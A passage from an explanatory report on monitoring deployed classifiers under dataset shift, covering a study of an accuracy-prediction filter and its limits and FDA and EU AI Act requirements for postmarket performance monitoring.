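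The satellite figures come from nearly 29,000 tests, but those tests use only 46 sets of images, combined with three trained networks and many splits of the source data. Several of the sets also overlap, since one might cover Europe and another the year 2014. The figures are therefore weaker evidence about the next shift than 29,000 independent tests would be.

The regression often overstated accuracy on the user's data, and by more when accuracy had fallen further. The filter still worked because accuracy fell faster than the overstatement grew, so the wrong decisions clustered close to the limit. When the team allowed a margin of 5 points, which is closer to what an operator would use, miscalibration did raise the false-pass rate. The choice of signals also matters. A filter using only the spread of the classifier's raw scores passed 81% of the unsuitable shifted datasets, while one using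 only the highest raw score passed 0.8%. The spread signal was also poorly calibrated on source data, so an operator could have spotted the problem in advance.

Pouget and colleagues acknowledge the filter's other limits. It covers covariate shift but not label shift, assesses only average accuracy, and assumes that the user supplies representative data and isn't trying to manipulate the result.

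### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical classifiers as devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, makes nonbinding recommendations. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft warns that performance may degrade after deployment and that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The draft is still not final, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finishing it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

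FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) comes closest to the operator's question. The agency asked hospitals and manufacturers what triggers a more intensive evaluation, how they define a loss of performance and how they respond to one. It also noted that the usual retrospective tests can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. FDA took comments until December 2025 and said the document was neither draft nor final guidance. In August 2026, FDA (2026) opened a similar consultation on devices that use generative AI that includes postmarket monitoring.

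Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written monitoring plan. Article 26 requires the organisations that use such a system to monitor it as well. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A shift alarm that nobody can explain might well count as such a reason, which would give these organisations a legal motive to write down the cause and the assumption.

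Neither regime sets out how the operator should decide. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that the FDA and European authorities stress monitoring but don't specify how to detect a loss of performance, and that many health systems lack the staff and infrastructure to monitor routinely. The AI Act doesn't set a tolerable error rate either, so the operator has to choose the 12%.
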